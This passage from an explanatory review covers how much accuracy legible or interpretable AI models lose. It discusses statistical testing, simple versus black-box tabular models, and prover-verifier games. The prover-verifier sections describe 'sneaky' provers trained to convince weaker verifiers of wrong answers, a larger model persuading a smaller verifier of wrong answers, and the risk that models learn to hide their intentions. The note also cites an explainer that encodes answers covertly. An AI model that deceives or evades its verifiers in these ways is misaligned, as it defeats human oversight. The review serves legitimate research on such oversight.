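| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

The four methods lost between 1.8 and 5.0 points of accuracy, but the rule excluded any loss above 5 points. It also favoured settings near that limit because it chose the most legible one allowed, so a setting with more pixels and no loss may have existed. Jethani and colleagues stated the rule and used it to compare explanations. Their figures are not evidence that legibility lowers accuracy by at most 5 points, because the rule imposed that limit.

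The rule also used the number of pixels as a measure of legibility. L2X reached 96.0% accuracy by selecting a single pixel, which cannot contain enough information to identify a digit. The part of the system that selected the pixel had access to the whole image and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel. Jethani and colleagues showed this with a separate classifier that could not learn the code because it was trained on random sets of pixels. Its accuracy on L2X's pixels was close to the 10% expected from guessing. For their own method, REAL-X, the loss grows from 4.0 to 11.1 points, although 11.1 may be somewhat too high because the separate classifier has to work with any set of pixels.

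### Why "not significant" does not mean zero

On chest X-rays, the same rule led to an accuracy of 75% for L2X and 78% for the model that used the whole image. The test set had only 300 X-rays, so chance could easily produce a 3-point gap, and a test might well find that the difference is not statistically significant. That result would not show that the constraint did not reduce accuracy, because data that are compatible with no difference may be equally compatible with a large one.

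Power is the probability that a study detects a difference that really exists. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning a test of language models. If the two systems answer separate sets of questions, have accuracies p₁ and p₂, and differ by d, the number of questions each needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. If both accuracies are near 80% and differ by 1 point, n = 7.85 × 0.32 / 0.0001, or about 25,000 questions for each system.

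Many tests are far smaller. With 1,000 questions per system, a study has 80% power only for a gap of about 5 points, and would miss a real cost of 2 points four times out of five. When it did detect that cost, it would exaggerate it, because only a measured gap of at least 3.5 points would count as significant. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) warns about this exaggeration in language research generally. Small studies of legibility can therefore disagree about the same modest cost, with some reporting no cost and others overstating it.

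Giving both systems the same questions greatly reduces the number of questions needed. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in their scores, so the result depends only on the questions that only one system gets right. The number needed is then roughly 7.85 × (share of questions that only one system gets right) / d².

| Cost to detect | Separate questions, per system | Same questions, 20% disagreement | Same questions, 10% disagreement |
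|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,000 | 630 | 310 |
| 2 points | 6,300 | 3,900 | 2,000 |
| 1 point | 25,000 | 16,000 | 7,800 |

Two systems with 80% accuracy and unrelated mistakes would disagree on 32% of questions, and testing both on the same questions would then save only the work of writing a second set. The smallest detectable difference therefore depends on the systems being compared as well as the test set, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out. A legible model trained from scratch probably disagrees with its baseline more often than a lightly modified copy would, so detecting the same difference requires a larger test.

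Miller adds that related questions, such as several about one passage, provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. In one case, accounting for this tripled the standard error. When a model's answers vary, asking each question several times makes it possible to detect smaller gaps. In his example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gap from about 13 points to 7.5.

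### Testing for equivalence

A researcher can support a claim of zero cost with an equivalence test, which reverses the usual test by starting from the assumption that the systems differ by at least some margin. The researcher chooses the margin in advance, calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference, and declares the systems equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin.

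Suppose a baseline and a legible system answer the same 1,000 questions and disagree on 100. Only the baseline is right on 53, and only the legible system is right on 47. The measured cost is 0.6 points, with a 90% interval from −1.0 to 2.2. An ordinary test finds no significant difference. An equivalence test succeeds with a 3-point margin but fails with a 2-point margin. The study can report that the cost is probably below 2.2 points, which is more informative than "no significant cost".

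Researchers seldom report this much. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that compressing a language model, usually by storing its parameters less precisely, left its quality practically unchanged. None had a numerical margin set in advance, and ten included no number, only phrases such as "negligible". Singh does not call any of the claims false. A claim that a legibility constraint does not reduce capability has the same logical form, although compression is not itself a legibility constraint.

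For an equivalence test on shared questions, Singh calculates the number of questions needed as (1.645 + 0.842)² × (share of disagreement) / margin². Compressed models typically disagreed with their originals on 12% of questions, which gives 825 questions for a 3-point margin, 1,855 for 2 points and 7,420 for 1 point. Singh says these numbers give 80% power, which is correct for the one-sided claim that the capability loss is below the margin. For the claim that the difference is within the margin in both directions, power is only 60%, because chance can push the estimate too far either way. Reaching 80% takes about 39% more questions. All these figures assume that the true difference is zero. If the true loss is 1 point and the margin is 2, the study needs four times as many questions.

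A study has to set its equivalence margin before seeing the results, because the verdict can depend on it. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language-model designs. With a margin of 0.02 in loss, five pairs were equivalent, and with 0.03 all ten were. A wide margin can also make a detectable difference count as equivalence. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four of the 12 models had detectably different scores in the two languages, by up to 4.8 points, but all 12 passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. If a baseline is 90% accurate, a 10-point margin would let a legible system make twice as many mistakes and still count as equally capable.

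A good margin reflects the smallest loss that matters to the user. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) justifies its margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale by comparing it with the spread of scores and the usual disagreement between human raters. It also reports wider margins. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin the data support, like the 2.2 points in the example above, instead of choosing one, so readers can apply their own standard.

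Two systems with equal scores can also get different questions right. Singh examined 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models and found 145 with exactly equal accuracy. In 128 of these, the models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, on a test of 198 questions, 17% of the answers changed from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right. If a legible medical model had the same accuracy as its baseline but made its mistakes on more urgent cases, it would be seriously worse in a way the average doesn't show.

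The scoring program can also create or conceal a difference. In one of Singh's experiments, changing how a program extracted the final answer from a model's text raised the model's score on school mathematics from 23.2% to 56.6%, with no change to the text. This risk is greater for studies of readable output, because legibility training may change how a model presents its answer. Researchers should check by hand some of the answers that the program marked wrong on each side of the comparison.

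A claim that a method does not reduce capability also needs several training runs. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, one design trained twice from different random starting points gave detectably different results.

### Easy tests hide costs

A legible system can score the same as its baseline because the test is too easy to show a difference between them. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) compares an improvement from 80% to 81% with one from 98% to 98.1%. Both remove 5% of the errors, but detecting the second takes about a hundred times as much data.

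Card and colleagues estimated the smallest gaps that studies could reliably detect on popular language tests. On SST-2, which asks whether film reviews are positive, the best system in 2020 was 97.2% accurate and the test had 1,821 items. A new system had to differ from it by about 1 percentage point for a study to have 80% power, but the average improvement researchers had claimed was 0.57 points. If a legible system scored 1 point lower than the best system, it would make 36% more mistakes, and a study would still miss the difference one time in five.

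Easy questions also shrink the measured loss when the loss occurs only on hard ones. Suppose 95% of a test's questions are so easy that both systems always answer them correctly. On the remaining 5%, the baseline is right 60% of the time and the legible system 40%. Their overall scores are 98% and 97%, so the measured loss is 1 point. On the hard questions alone, it would be 20 points. If the systems disagreed on 40% of the hard questions, about 80 such questions would be enough to detect that loss with 80% power.

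## Do simple models match black boxes on tables of data?

Banks, hospitals and courts keep much of their information in tables, with a row for each case and a column for each feature, such as age or income. Researchers have long reported that legible models predict almost as well as black boxes on this kind of data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often have more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones.

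### Rudin's argument

Rudin uses the word "myth", but she makes a narrower claim, that complex classifiers often have no significant advantage over simple ones when the data are structured and the features are meaningful. The complex classifiers include neural networks and boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The simple ones include logistic regression and short lists of rules. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but she thinks vision models can also be made understandable in some ways without losing accuracy.

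Her best-known example is predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, uses more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS searched for the best short list of rules and found one with three rules. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS and the three rules had similar rates of false positives and false negatives.

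A court could therefore replace COMPAS with a free, readable model and probably lose no accuracy. But this comparison is weak evidence of how much capability a model loses by being interpretable, because COMPAS may be far from the best unconstrained model. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks from its documentation that it would be interpretable if its owner didn't keep it secret. Other studies she cites are better evidence, because they compared interpretable models with standard machine-learning methods. The two predicted reoffending about equally well, for several definitions of reoffending and many types of crime.

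Rudin's second example is a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then to explain it. Rudin and her teammates submitted an interpretable model instead. She reports that it performed as well as the black boxes, and it won a prize.

Short models can also be less exposed to data-entry errors, an advantage that doesn't show up in tests on clean data. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 factors has a 73% chance of containing at least one error. The three rules use only age, sex and number of prior offences, so the chance of an error is 3%.

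Rudin suggests that governments could ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same problem. Either rule would turn the measurement of lost capability into a legal question, and the ban would need to state what margin counts as "equally well".

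### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Rudin explains these results with the Rashomon effect, Breiman's name for the existence of many good models of the same data. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) made the idea precise in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, later retitled *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*. They start with a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose training error is within a chosen amount θ of the lowest error. The Rashomon ratio, R, is the share of the class in this set.

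If R is large, a simple model is more likely to be in the set. Suppose that the simple models are n random picks from the whole class. The chance that at least one of them is nearly as good as the best is then approximately

1 − (1 − R)ⁿ.

In one example, the class has 100,000 models. If 1% of them are close to the best, 526 simple models are enough for a guarantee that holds with 99% probability. If only 0.1% are close to the best, it takes 5,156 simple models.

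Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are not really picked at random. A more realistic version of the argument assumes instead that every complex model has a simple model close to it, and that a small change to a model causes only a small change in its error. Under these assumptions, a large Rashomon set implies that an accurate simple model exists.

Researchers can't directly check whether a real problem meets the conditions, because the conditions concern errors on unseen cases. Semenova and colleagues therefore suggest testing indirectly by running several standard algorithms, which is easier than searching for the best simple model. If the algorithms perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large and a search for a simple model may be worthwhile.

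They also enlarged the class of models, for example by allowing deeper trees. On all 52 datasets they tried, the lowest training error first fell, then stayed about level while the Rashomon ratio shrank.

Noisy outcomes help simple models. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that noisier data lead to larger Rashomon ratios, partly because of how people usually train models on such data. Noise also shrinks the measured gap in accuracy between black boxes and simple models. In a made-up example, a black box identifies the underlying risk group correctly for 95% of people and a simple model does so for 90%. If chance then reverses the outcome for 30% of people, the models' accuracies are 68% and 66%. The measured gap falls from 5 points to 2, although the black box is still 5 points better at identifying the risk group.

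Simple models need meaningful features because a short rule can only use the columns in the table. A rule about "number of prior offences" can be accurate because someone has already turned a criminal record into a useful number. No short rule about single pixels could recognise a bird. Part of the simple model's accuracy therefore comes from the work of the people who prepared the table.

### Models that add up curves

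Much of the recent evidence concerns generalised additive models (GAMs), which are more flexible than short rule lists. A GAM has one curve for each feature and adds up their values:

prediction = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_k(x_k).

In a model of hospital risk, for example, g₁ could be a curve for age that is flat until 60 and then rises steeply, and g₂ could be a U-shaped curve for blood pressure. A reader can plot each curve and see how much its feature adds to the total at each value. Linear regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. To predict a probability, the model applies the logistic function to the total, as logistic regression does.

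A basic GAM can't represent an interaction, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose two medicines are harmless separately but cause a reaction in 40% of patients who take both. With equal numbers of patients in each group, the best additive fit to the risks is poor:

| Medicines taken | True risk | Best additive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | −10% |
| A only | 0% | 10% |
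| B only | 0% | 10% |
| Both | 40% | 30% |

Converting the total into a probability would remove the impossible negative risk, but the model would still have no term for the combination. Modern GAMs often add terms for selected pairs of features, and a reader can view each as a coloured grid. One such model is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). Like boosted trees, it learns from many small trees, but each tree that shapes its curves and grids can use only one feature or one pair.

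### What the comparisons found

*Trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for predictive in silico modeling* (Johansson et al., 2011) compared transparent and opaque models on 16 biopharmaceutical classification tasks. The opaque models, including ensembles that combine many separate models, were generally more accurate, but often only slightly. The study predates EBMs and most current black boxes, so the accuracy gap may be different for today's models.

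Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested newer models, comparing seven kinds of GAM with seven other common kinds of machine-learning model on 20 datasets. They searched extensively for good settings for both groups. In total they did 68,500 runs, or about 245 for each model on each dataset, including repeated runs on different splits of the data. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data.

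That conclusion means the more legible model doesn't always predict worse, but GAMs could still be slightly less accurate on average. Kruschel and colleagues also judged legibility themselves, by examining the models' plots.

The broadest evidence comes from Doohan, Kook and Burke's *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a review of 143 papers that tested GAMs and neural networks on the same real data, with 430 datasets in total. They found no consistent evidence that either was better on the most common measures of performance. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more features, although this advantage narrowed over time.

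The neural networks in the review may have been a weak comparison for GAMs. Burning Cost (2026), a blog about insurance pricing, points out that their median size was only 21 parameters, which is the size of a network with three inputs and four hidden units. Many of the papers did not report network sizes, so the true median is uncertain. The review therefore shows that GAMs match the neural networks that researchers in fields such as engineering and medicine typically tried. That is useful to those researchers, but it doesn't establish that GAMs match the best black boxes.

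### A test with equal tuning

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a continually updated benchmark for tabular data, gives a better estimate of the gap. It compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets, selected by hand from 1,053 used in earlier research. Nearly every kind of model, including the additive model EBM, was tested with one default configuration and 200 random ones. EBM's creators, who had reason to want it to do well, supplied the ranges for its search.

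TabArena rates models with Elo scores, as in chess. A model with a 400-point lead should beat its rival on about 10 datasets out of 11. The last column of the table shows each tuned model's average gap to the best model on each dataset. A value of 15% means the best model's error was 15% lower on average.

| Model | Elo, default settings | Elo, tuned | Elo, tuned and combined | Distance from best, tuned |
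|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 | 7.8% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 | 9.0% |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 | 9.8% |
| EBM (additive) | 1202 | 1236 | 1292 | 15.0% |
| Random forest (many averaged trees) | 1000 | 1150 | 1201 | 15.9% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 856 | 882 | 919 | 31.4% |

"Combined" means that the program takes a weighted average of several tuned versions of the same model.

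Tuned CatBoost leads tuned EBM by 239 points, so it should win on about 80% of datasets, but the gap in error is smaller than that win rate might suggest. If the averages in the last column held on a single dataset, EBM's error would be about 8% higher than CatBoost's. One of TabArena's measures is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If CatBoost had an AUC of 0.900, EBM would have about 0.892.

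The gap between EBM and LightGBM depends heavily on tuning. With default settings, they have almost the same Elo score, so a study that tuned neither would probably find that each wins on about half the datasets. After both are tuned, LightGBM should win on 77% of datasets, because tuning raises its score by 244 points and EBM's by only 34. The result also depends on which black box is the baseline, since CatBoost, even untuned, should beat tuned EBM on about three-quarters of datasets.

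The average also hides variation between datasets. With default settings, EBM and LightGBM had the same average rank, about 25th of 44 entries. But on another average that gives more weight to top places, EBM scored 13 and LightGBM 22, where lower is better. EBM therefore seems to have been near the top on some datasets and well behind on others. A version of EBM ranked first on two of the 51 datasets.

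The tuned EBM made a thousand predictions in 0.02 seconds, compared with 0.08 for CatBoost and 0.33 for LightGBM.

Some of the test's design choices could exaggerate or hide the capability lost by using human-understandable models. Erickson and colleagues didn't construct new features from the datasets, and say that doing so could change the ranking. Rudin's argument concerns the whole modeling process, including that step, so TabArena doesn't test it fully. Erickson and colleagues also let EBM exceed the one-hour training limit, but this affected under 1% of its configurations.

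TabArena's EBM is also harder to read than a single EBM, because the benchmark averages eight versions trained on different parts of the data. When the task is to predict a number, the average of eight additive models is still additive, so a reader can average their curves. If the program averages probabilities instead, the result is not exactly a sum of curves. The "combined" version adds more models and has the same problem.

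The choice of datasets can also determine the result. *When Trees Outdo Neural Networks* describes a benchmark that kept only datasets on which linear or logistic regression did about 5% worse than a neural network or boosted trees. That benchmark can't show that linear models match black boxes, because it excludes the datasets on which they do. TabArena has no such rule, but it leaves out datasets with fewer than 500 training examples, where simple models often do well.

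TabArena also complicates the test that Semenova and colleagues proposed. Well-tuned boosted trees and neural networks have similar average errors on its datasets, but EBM does clearly worse than both. Similar results from several black boxes may only show that they all capture interactions that a simpler model misses. The test is probably more informative if at least one of the algorithms is simple.

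### Larger tables, more interactions and stronger black boxes

Simple models should fall further behind as datasets grow, because a flexible model's estimation error shrinks. Doohan and colleagues found that neural networks did better on larger datasets, which fits this explanation. TabArena only covers datasets with up to 250,000 training examples, and Burning Cost notes that the 430-dataset review doesn't show which model is best for an insurer with ten million policies.

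Interactions between features cause a different problem, because more data doesn't help a model that can't represent them. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs lose performance where interactions among many features dominate, although they remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets. Adding terms for pairs of features may not be enough. For example, if a reaction occurs only when three medicines are taken together, a model with a term for every possible pair still can't represent it exactly.

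Tabular foundation models weaken the case for simple models on small datasets too. Developers train such a model on many tables in advance. A user then gives it the rows of a new table as examples, and it predicts the missing outcomes without further training. In effect, it has already learned what tables are usually like, so it has less to learn from a few hundred rows.

In the 2025 version of TabArena, versions of three foundation models were the best entry on 29 of the 51 datasets. One of them, TabPFNv2, could handle at most 10,000 training examples and 500 features. It ran on only 33 datasets but was clearly ahead of the other models on those. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reports that the best boosted trees had fallen to ninth place on the leaderboard by mid-2026.

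AIMultiple, a technology research firm, compared foundation models with older methods in 2026. The figures are average AUC, and "mixed" tables contain categories as well as numbers.

| Size and type of table | Best foundation model | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 rows, numbers only | 93.7% | 91.2% (logistic regression) |
| 1,001 to 10,000 rows, mixed | 85.5% | 83.4% (CatBoost) |
| Over 10,000 rows, numbers only | 99.6% | 97.0% (XGBoost, boosted trees) |
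| Over 10,000 rows, mixed | 89.2% | 87.6% (LightGBM) |

Logistic regression was only 2.5 points behind the best foundation model on small tables of numbers, and its AUC was 77.5% on small mixed tables. Some groups contain few datasets, so the exact gaps are uncertain. In the third row, the 2.6-point difference means that the boosted trees fell short of a perfect score by more than seven times as much as the other model.

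These results increase the capability lost by choosing an additive model, even if that model is unchanged, because the loss is measured against the best system available. A 2022 study could have correctly found that a GAM matched every black box on a small medical dataset, and the same GAM could now be behind. The comparison is not between models trained on the same data, since the foundation model also learned from tables that were not used to train the GAM. That difference may not matter to a hospital that can simply download the foundation model, but it does matter to a researcher who wants to know how much capability is lost to additivity itself.

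### Is the additive model still legible?

A GAM with ten curves is easy to inspect, but one with hundreds of terms may not be. A table with 20 features has 190 possible pairs of features, and one with 100 has 4,950. EBMs usually include only some of these pairs, but every added term makes the model harder to understand even as it improves the fit. Rudin recommends sparse models for structured data partly because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. By that standard, an EBM with 100 curves is a poor example of the models she defends, even though researchers classify it as interpretable.

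*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* calls a model simulatable if a person can work through the whole of it, and decomposable if a person can understand each part separately. It classes small decision trees as simulatable and EBMs as only decomposable. A bank clerk can probably explain one refused loan with an EBM by listing the few features that lowered the applicant's score the most. A regulator would find it much harder to work out how the model treats every kind of applicant.

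The same study shows how much accuracy people might lose by requiring a model they can simulate. It tuned 16 interpretable methods, using up to 50 trials per method on each dataset. In 79 tasks with two possible outcomes, EBMs had a slight advantage, and the scores of most other methods, including decision trees with at most six levels of questions, overlapped widely. In 137 tasks that required predicting a number, EBMs were clearly better than decision trees. But symbolic regression, which searches for a formula and also counts as simulatable, did about as well as EBMs. The study compared interpretable models only with each other, so it did not measure how much capability is lost by choosing one over a black box. It also did not test whether people could follow the formulas.

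Bell and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, compared models in two areas of public policy and tested how well people understood them. They measured explainability by, for example, whether people could anticipate a model's output or name its most important feature. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which seems to support Rudin. But black boxes were as easy for people to understand as the supposedly interpretable models, which casts doubt on those labels. More information about a model also sometimes confused people.

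If people understand a GAM no better than boosted trees, a developer who accepts the 8% of extra error estimated from TabArena gains no legibility. TabArena doesn't measure human understanding, and Bell and colleagues studied it in only two policy areas, so nobody yet knows how much GAMs improve people's understanding across a broad range of tables.

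## Why did checkable mathematics solutions cost much accuracy in one study and none in another?

Language models can solve a mathematics problem correctly and still write a solution that nobody can follow. Two studies measured how much accuracy a model loses when training also makes its solutions checkable. Kirchner and colleagues found a large loss on school mathematics. Kim and Lee, at the South Korean university KAIST, found almost none in a study published in February 2026 and revised in June. The results differ mainly because Kirchner's team used one text as both the model's working and its proof, while Kim and Lee let one model solve the problem freely and trained another to write up the solution.

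### How a prover-verifier game works

Both studies train their models with a prover-verifier game, which *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) introduced. In this game, a trusted but weaker model, the verifier, has to decide whether an answer from a powerful but untrusted model, the prover, is right. The idea comes from the theory of computation, where researchers study how someone with little computing power can check the claims of someone with much more.

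A successful game has two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts all its solutions. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even one that a prover of the same kind wrote to deceive it. Soundness alone is not enough, because a verifier that rejected everything would be sound but useless.

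Neural networks achieve neither property perfectly, so researchers measure how close they come. Measured soundness depends on which deceptions the researchers try. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to hard science questions before a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs. When the researchers also told Sonnet that its verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, the number rose to 18. Another strategy might succeed more often, so these results don't put an upper limit on how often Haiku would accept wrong answers.

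The order of play matters too. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers* proves that the game has bad solutions if the prover commits to a strategy first. Kirchner and colleagues therefore treat the verifier as moving first, so its standard must still work after the prover adapts to it. They prove that a stable outcome of this version is both complete and sound, provided the prover could be any function from problems to solutions. Real models are more limited, and training may not find the stable outcome.

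In practice, their training repeats two steps for several rounds:

1. The verifier sees correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem and learns to score the correct ones higher.
2. The prover practises in two roles, which a prompt assigns at random. In the helpful role, training rewards correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the "sneaky" role, it rewards incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.

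The next round's verifier also learns from the latest provers' solutions, so earlier deceptions tend to stop working. Both models restart from their original weights each round, and only the verifier's training examples change. In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), training ends when the sneaky prover can no longer write wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

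The exact form of the reward may explain some of the lost accuracy. The training program compares each solution's score with the average for that problem and role. The invented example below shows the reward for four solutions.

| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | +3 | −3 | +3 |
| Correct | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Correct | −1 | −1 | −1 |
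| Wrong | −3 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a correct solution that is less convincing than average earns −1, the same as an unconvincing wrong one. The prover may therefore abandon working methods that the small verifier can't follow.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to find mistakes. They did not show these solutions to people, so they have no estimate of how much this reward would reduce accuracy at the same level of human understanding.

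### What the original game cost

The prover and verifier both came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much compute as the prover's. Both had already been trained a little on mathematics written by people. The baseline was the same prover trained only to get the right final answer.

| Prover | Accuracy | How well people could check its solutions |
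|---|---|---|
| Before either kind of training | About 40% | Reliably |
| Trained only for correct answers | About 80% | With nearly twice as many errors |
| After the game | About 60% | About as well as before training |

Kim and Lee give approximate accuracies of 60% with the game and 80% with training for correctness alone, so the legibility constraint lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. OpenAI reports that training with the game improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone, which implies a starting accuracy of about 40%.

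To measure legibility, the researchers asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each solution and no paper, calculator or internet. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from every version of the prover. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than guessing, which left 15,983 judgements. They also excluded problems that the prover always got right or always got wrong, so the results describe problems of intermediate difficulty for the model.

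Training the prover for correctness alone made people slower and less accurate at checking its solutions, especially on problems it could not solve reliably. The solutions grew longer because the prover solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible even when the final answer was right. During the game, by contrast, people checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from one round to the next.

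People also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions as the rounds went on, though they still caught a fairly high share of them. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot with only ten contractors. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected their judgements.

In the human test, the answer key came from a program that counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, but the instructions told contractors to judge the whole solution. A contractor who rejected a solution with a correct answer because its reasoning was bad would therefore be marked wrong. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a study of models that write and check proofs, warns that a model can reach the right answer through flawed logic or lucky errors. If training only for correctness made such solutions more common, some of the contractors'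 extra errors were in fact sound judgements.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the verifier's size. With a verifier that had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions people would struggle to follow. Asked for the age of a girl's father, which was 45, one prover repeatedly wrote that it would define "useful concepts" and concluded that someone had paid 385 dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor. Kirchner and colleagues say badly chosen settings could explain both failures. They also suspect that a very small verifier can't check the solutions at all, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size.

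### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the loss of accuracy could be reduced by letting one model reason in any form and having a second turn its rough working into a clear proof. Kim and Lee built a system of this kind.

Kim and Lee first trained a solver to get correct answers, then kept it fixed. A separate translator received each problem with the solver's working. In its faithful role, the translator had to write a clear solution that kept the solver's reasoning and answer. In its sneaky role, it also saw the correct answer and had to write a convincing solution that reached a different answer. A verifier learned to judge the translator's solutions, and the game ran for eight rounds. Kim and Lee also reproduced the original game, in which one model both solves and explains.

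| System | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Reproduced original game | 22.3% |

Translation lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. The reproduced game lowered it by 34.7 points compared with the solver and kept about 27% of the solver's gain over the base model.

The argument for separating solving from explaining is that they require different kinds of writing. Someone working on a hard problem may test special cases, abandon wrong turns and use private shorthand, which can help find the answer but make a proof harder to read. If training penalises a model for writing this way, it may solve fewer problems. Kirchner and colleagues add that training a model's reasoning to look good might teach the model to hide its intentions.

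OpenAI's model performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, though the team had not put much effort into making its proofs readable. In Sequoia Capital's interview with the researchers, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alex Wei called the style of the proofs "a little atrocious". Three former medallists still agreed that each proof they graded was correct. Noam Brown said that ChatGPT could rewrite the proofs more readably and that they were still correct, but the team published the originals for transparency. Rewriting proofs after the model has solved the problems is therefore a plausible approach, but Brown gave no error rate for it.

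### Why the measured cost had to be close to zero

Kim and Lee rewarded the translator for keeping the solver's answer, and it did so 99.8% of the time. Changing the other 0.2% of answers could change accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The solver's accuracy was 57.0%, so the accuracy of the translated solutions had to be between 56.8% and 57.2%, however clear or confusing they were.

The faithful translator's task was also easy, because its prompt included the solver's final answer and told it to end with that answer. A translator that copied the solver's working word for word would have had no measured loss of accuracy, without making the solution any more legible.

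The 56.9% still shows that the translator rarely damaged a correct answer, which is necessary for a useful system. But the study also needs evidence that the translations were easier to check, and Kim and Lee did not test them on people.

One of their examples suggests why such a test matters. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem is to find the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculated 42 books for yesterday and 126 for today, then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote nearly the same two steps and gave the answer as 126. A reader can tell which solution is right only by working out the missing step. Most people could do that here, but a missing step in a harder problem could make a solution impossible to check in 45 seconds. One example doesn't show how often the translator left steps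 out.

The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and a translator that keeps its answers will also write up those wrong solutions. This is useful if the clearer version exposes the mistake, but if it makes the mistake look more convincing, people will accept more wrong answers even though the system's accuracy hasn't changed. A test with people would need to include these ordinary mistakes as well as deliberate deceptions.

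### How fair were the comparisons?

The table shows what the legible system and the baseline received in each study. The baseline is the prover trained only for correct answers in the original study and the solver without a translator in the later one.

| Condition | Original game | Solver with translator |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Same GPT-4-family prover on both sides | Same solver on both sides, trained from Llama-2-7b-chat |
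| Data | School problems plus 100,000 synthetic ones; the game reserves half for the verifier | Same solver, so the same data for solving; the translator has additional training |
| Training steps | 8,000 for the baseline; game rounds stop early | Same for solving; up to eight more rounds for explaining |
| Shared weights between roles | One model is both helpful and sneaky | Solver is separate from the translator |
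| Passes per answer | One on each side | Two for the legible system, one for the baseline |
| Room to reason before the proof | None | All of the solver's working |
| Tuning | Mainly the mix of examples for the game's verifier; standard settings for the rest | Same solver settings on both sides |
| Test of legibility | People with 45 seconds per solution | No human test |

Several of these differences could make the original game overestimate the accuracy lost by making solutions checkable. The program assigned roles at random, so the prover spent only about half its practice in the helpful role. The helpful prover's accuracy also fell towards the end of each round, which is when Kirchner and colleagues took the solutions for the human test. They think it may have fallen because the helpful prover shared weights with the sneaky one. Some of the loss may therefore come from teaching one model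 to give both right and wrong answers, which isn't necessary for writing clearly.

The baseline also used more computing power for each answer as its solutions grew longer. Solving a problem in several ways probably helped the baseline catch mistakes, but made its solutions harder to check within 45 seconds. Comparing solutions of equal length would separate the accuracy the model loses by writing clearly from the accuracy it loses by writing less.

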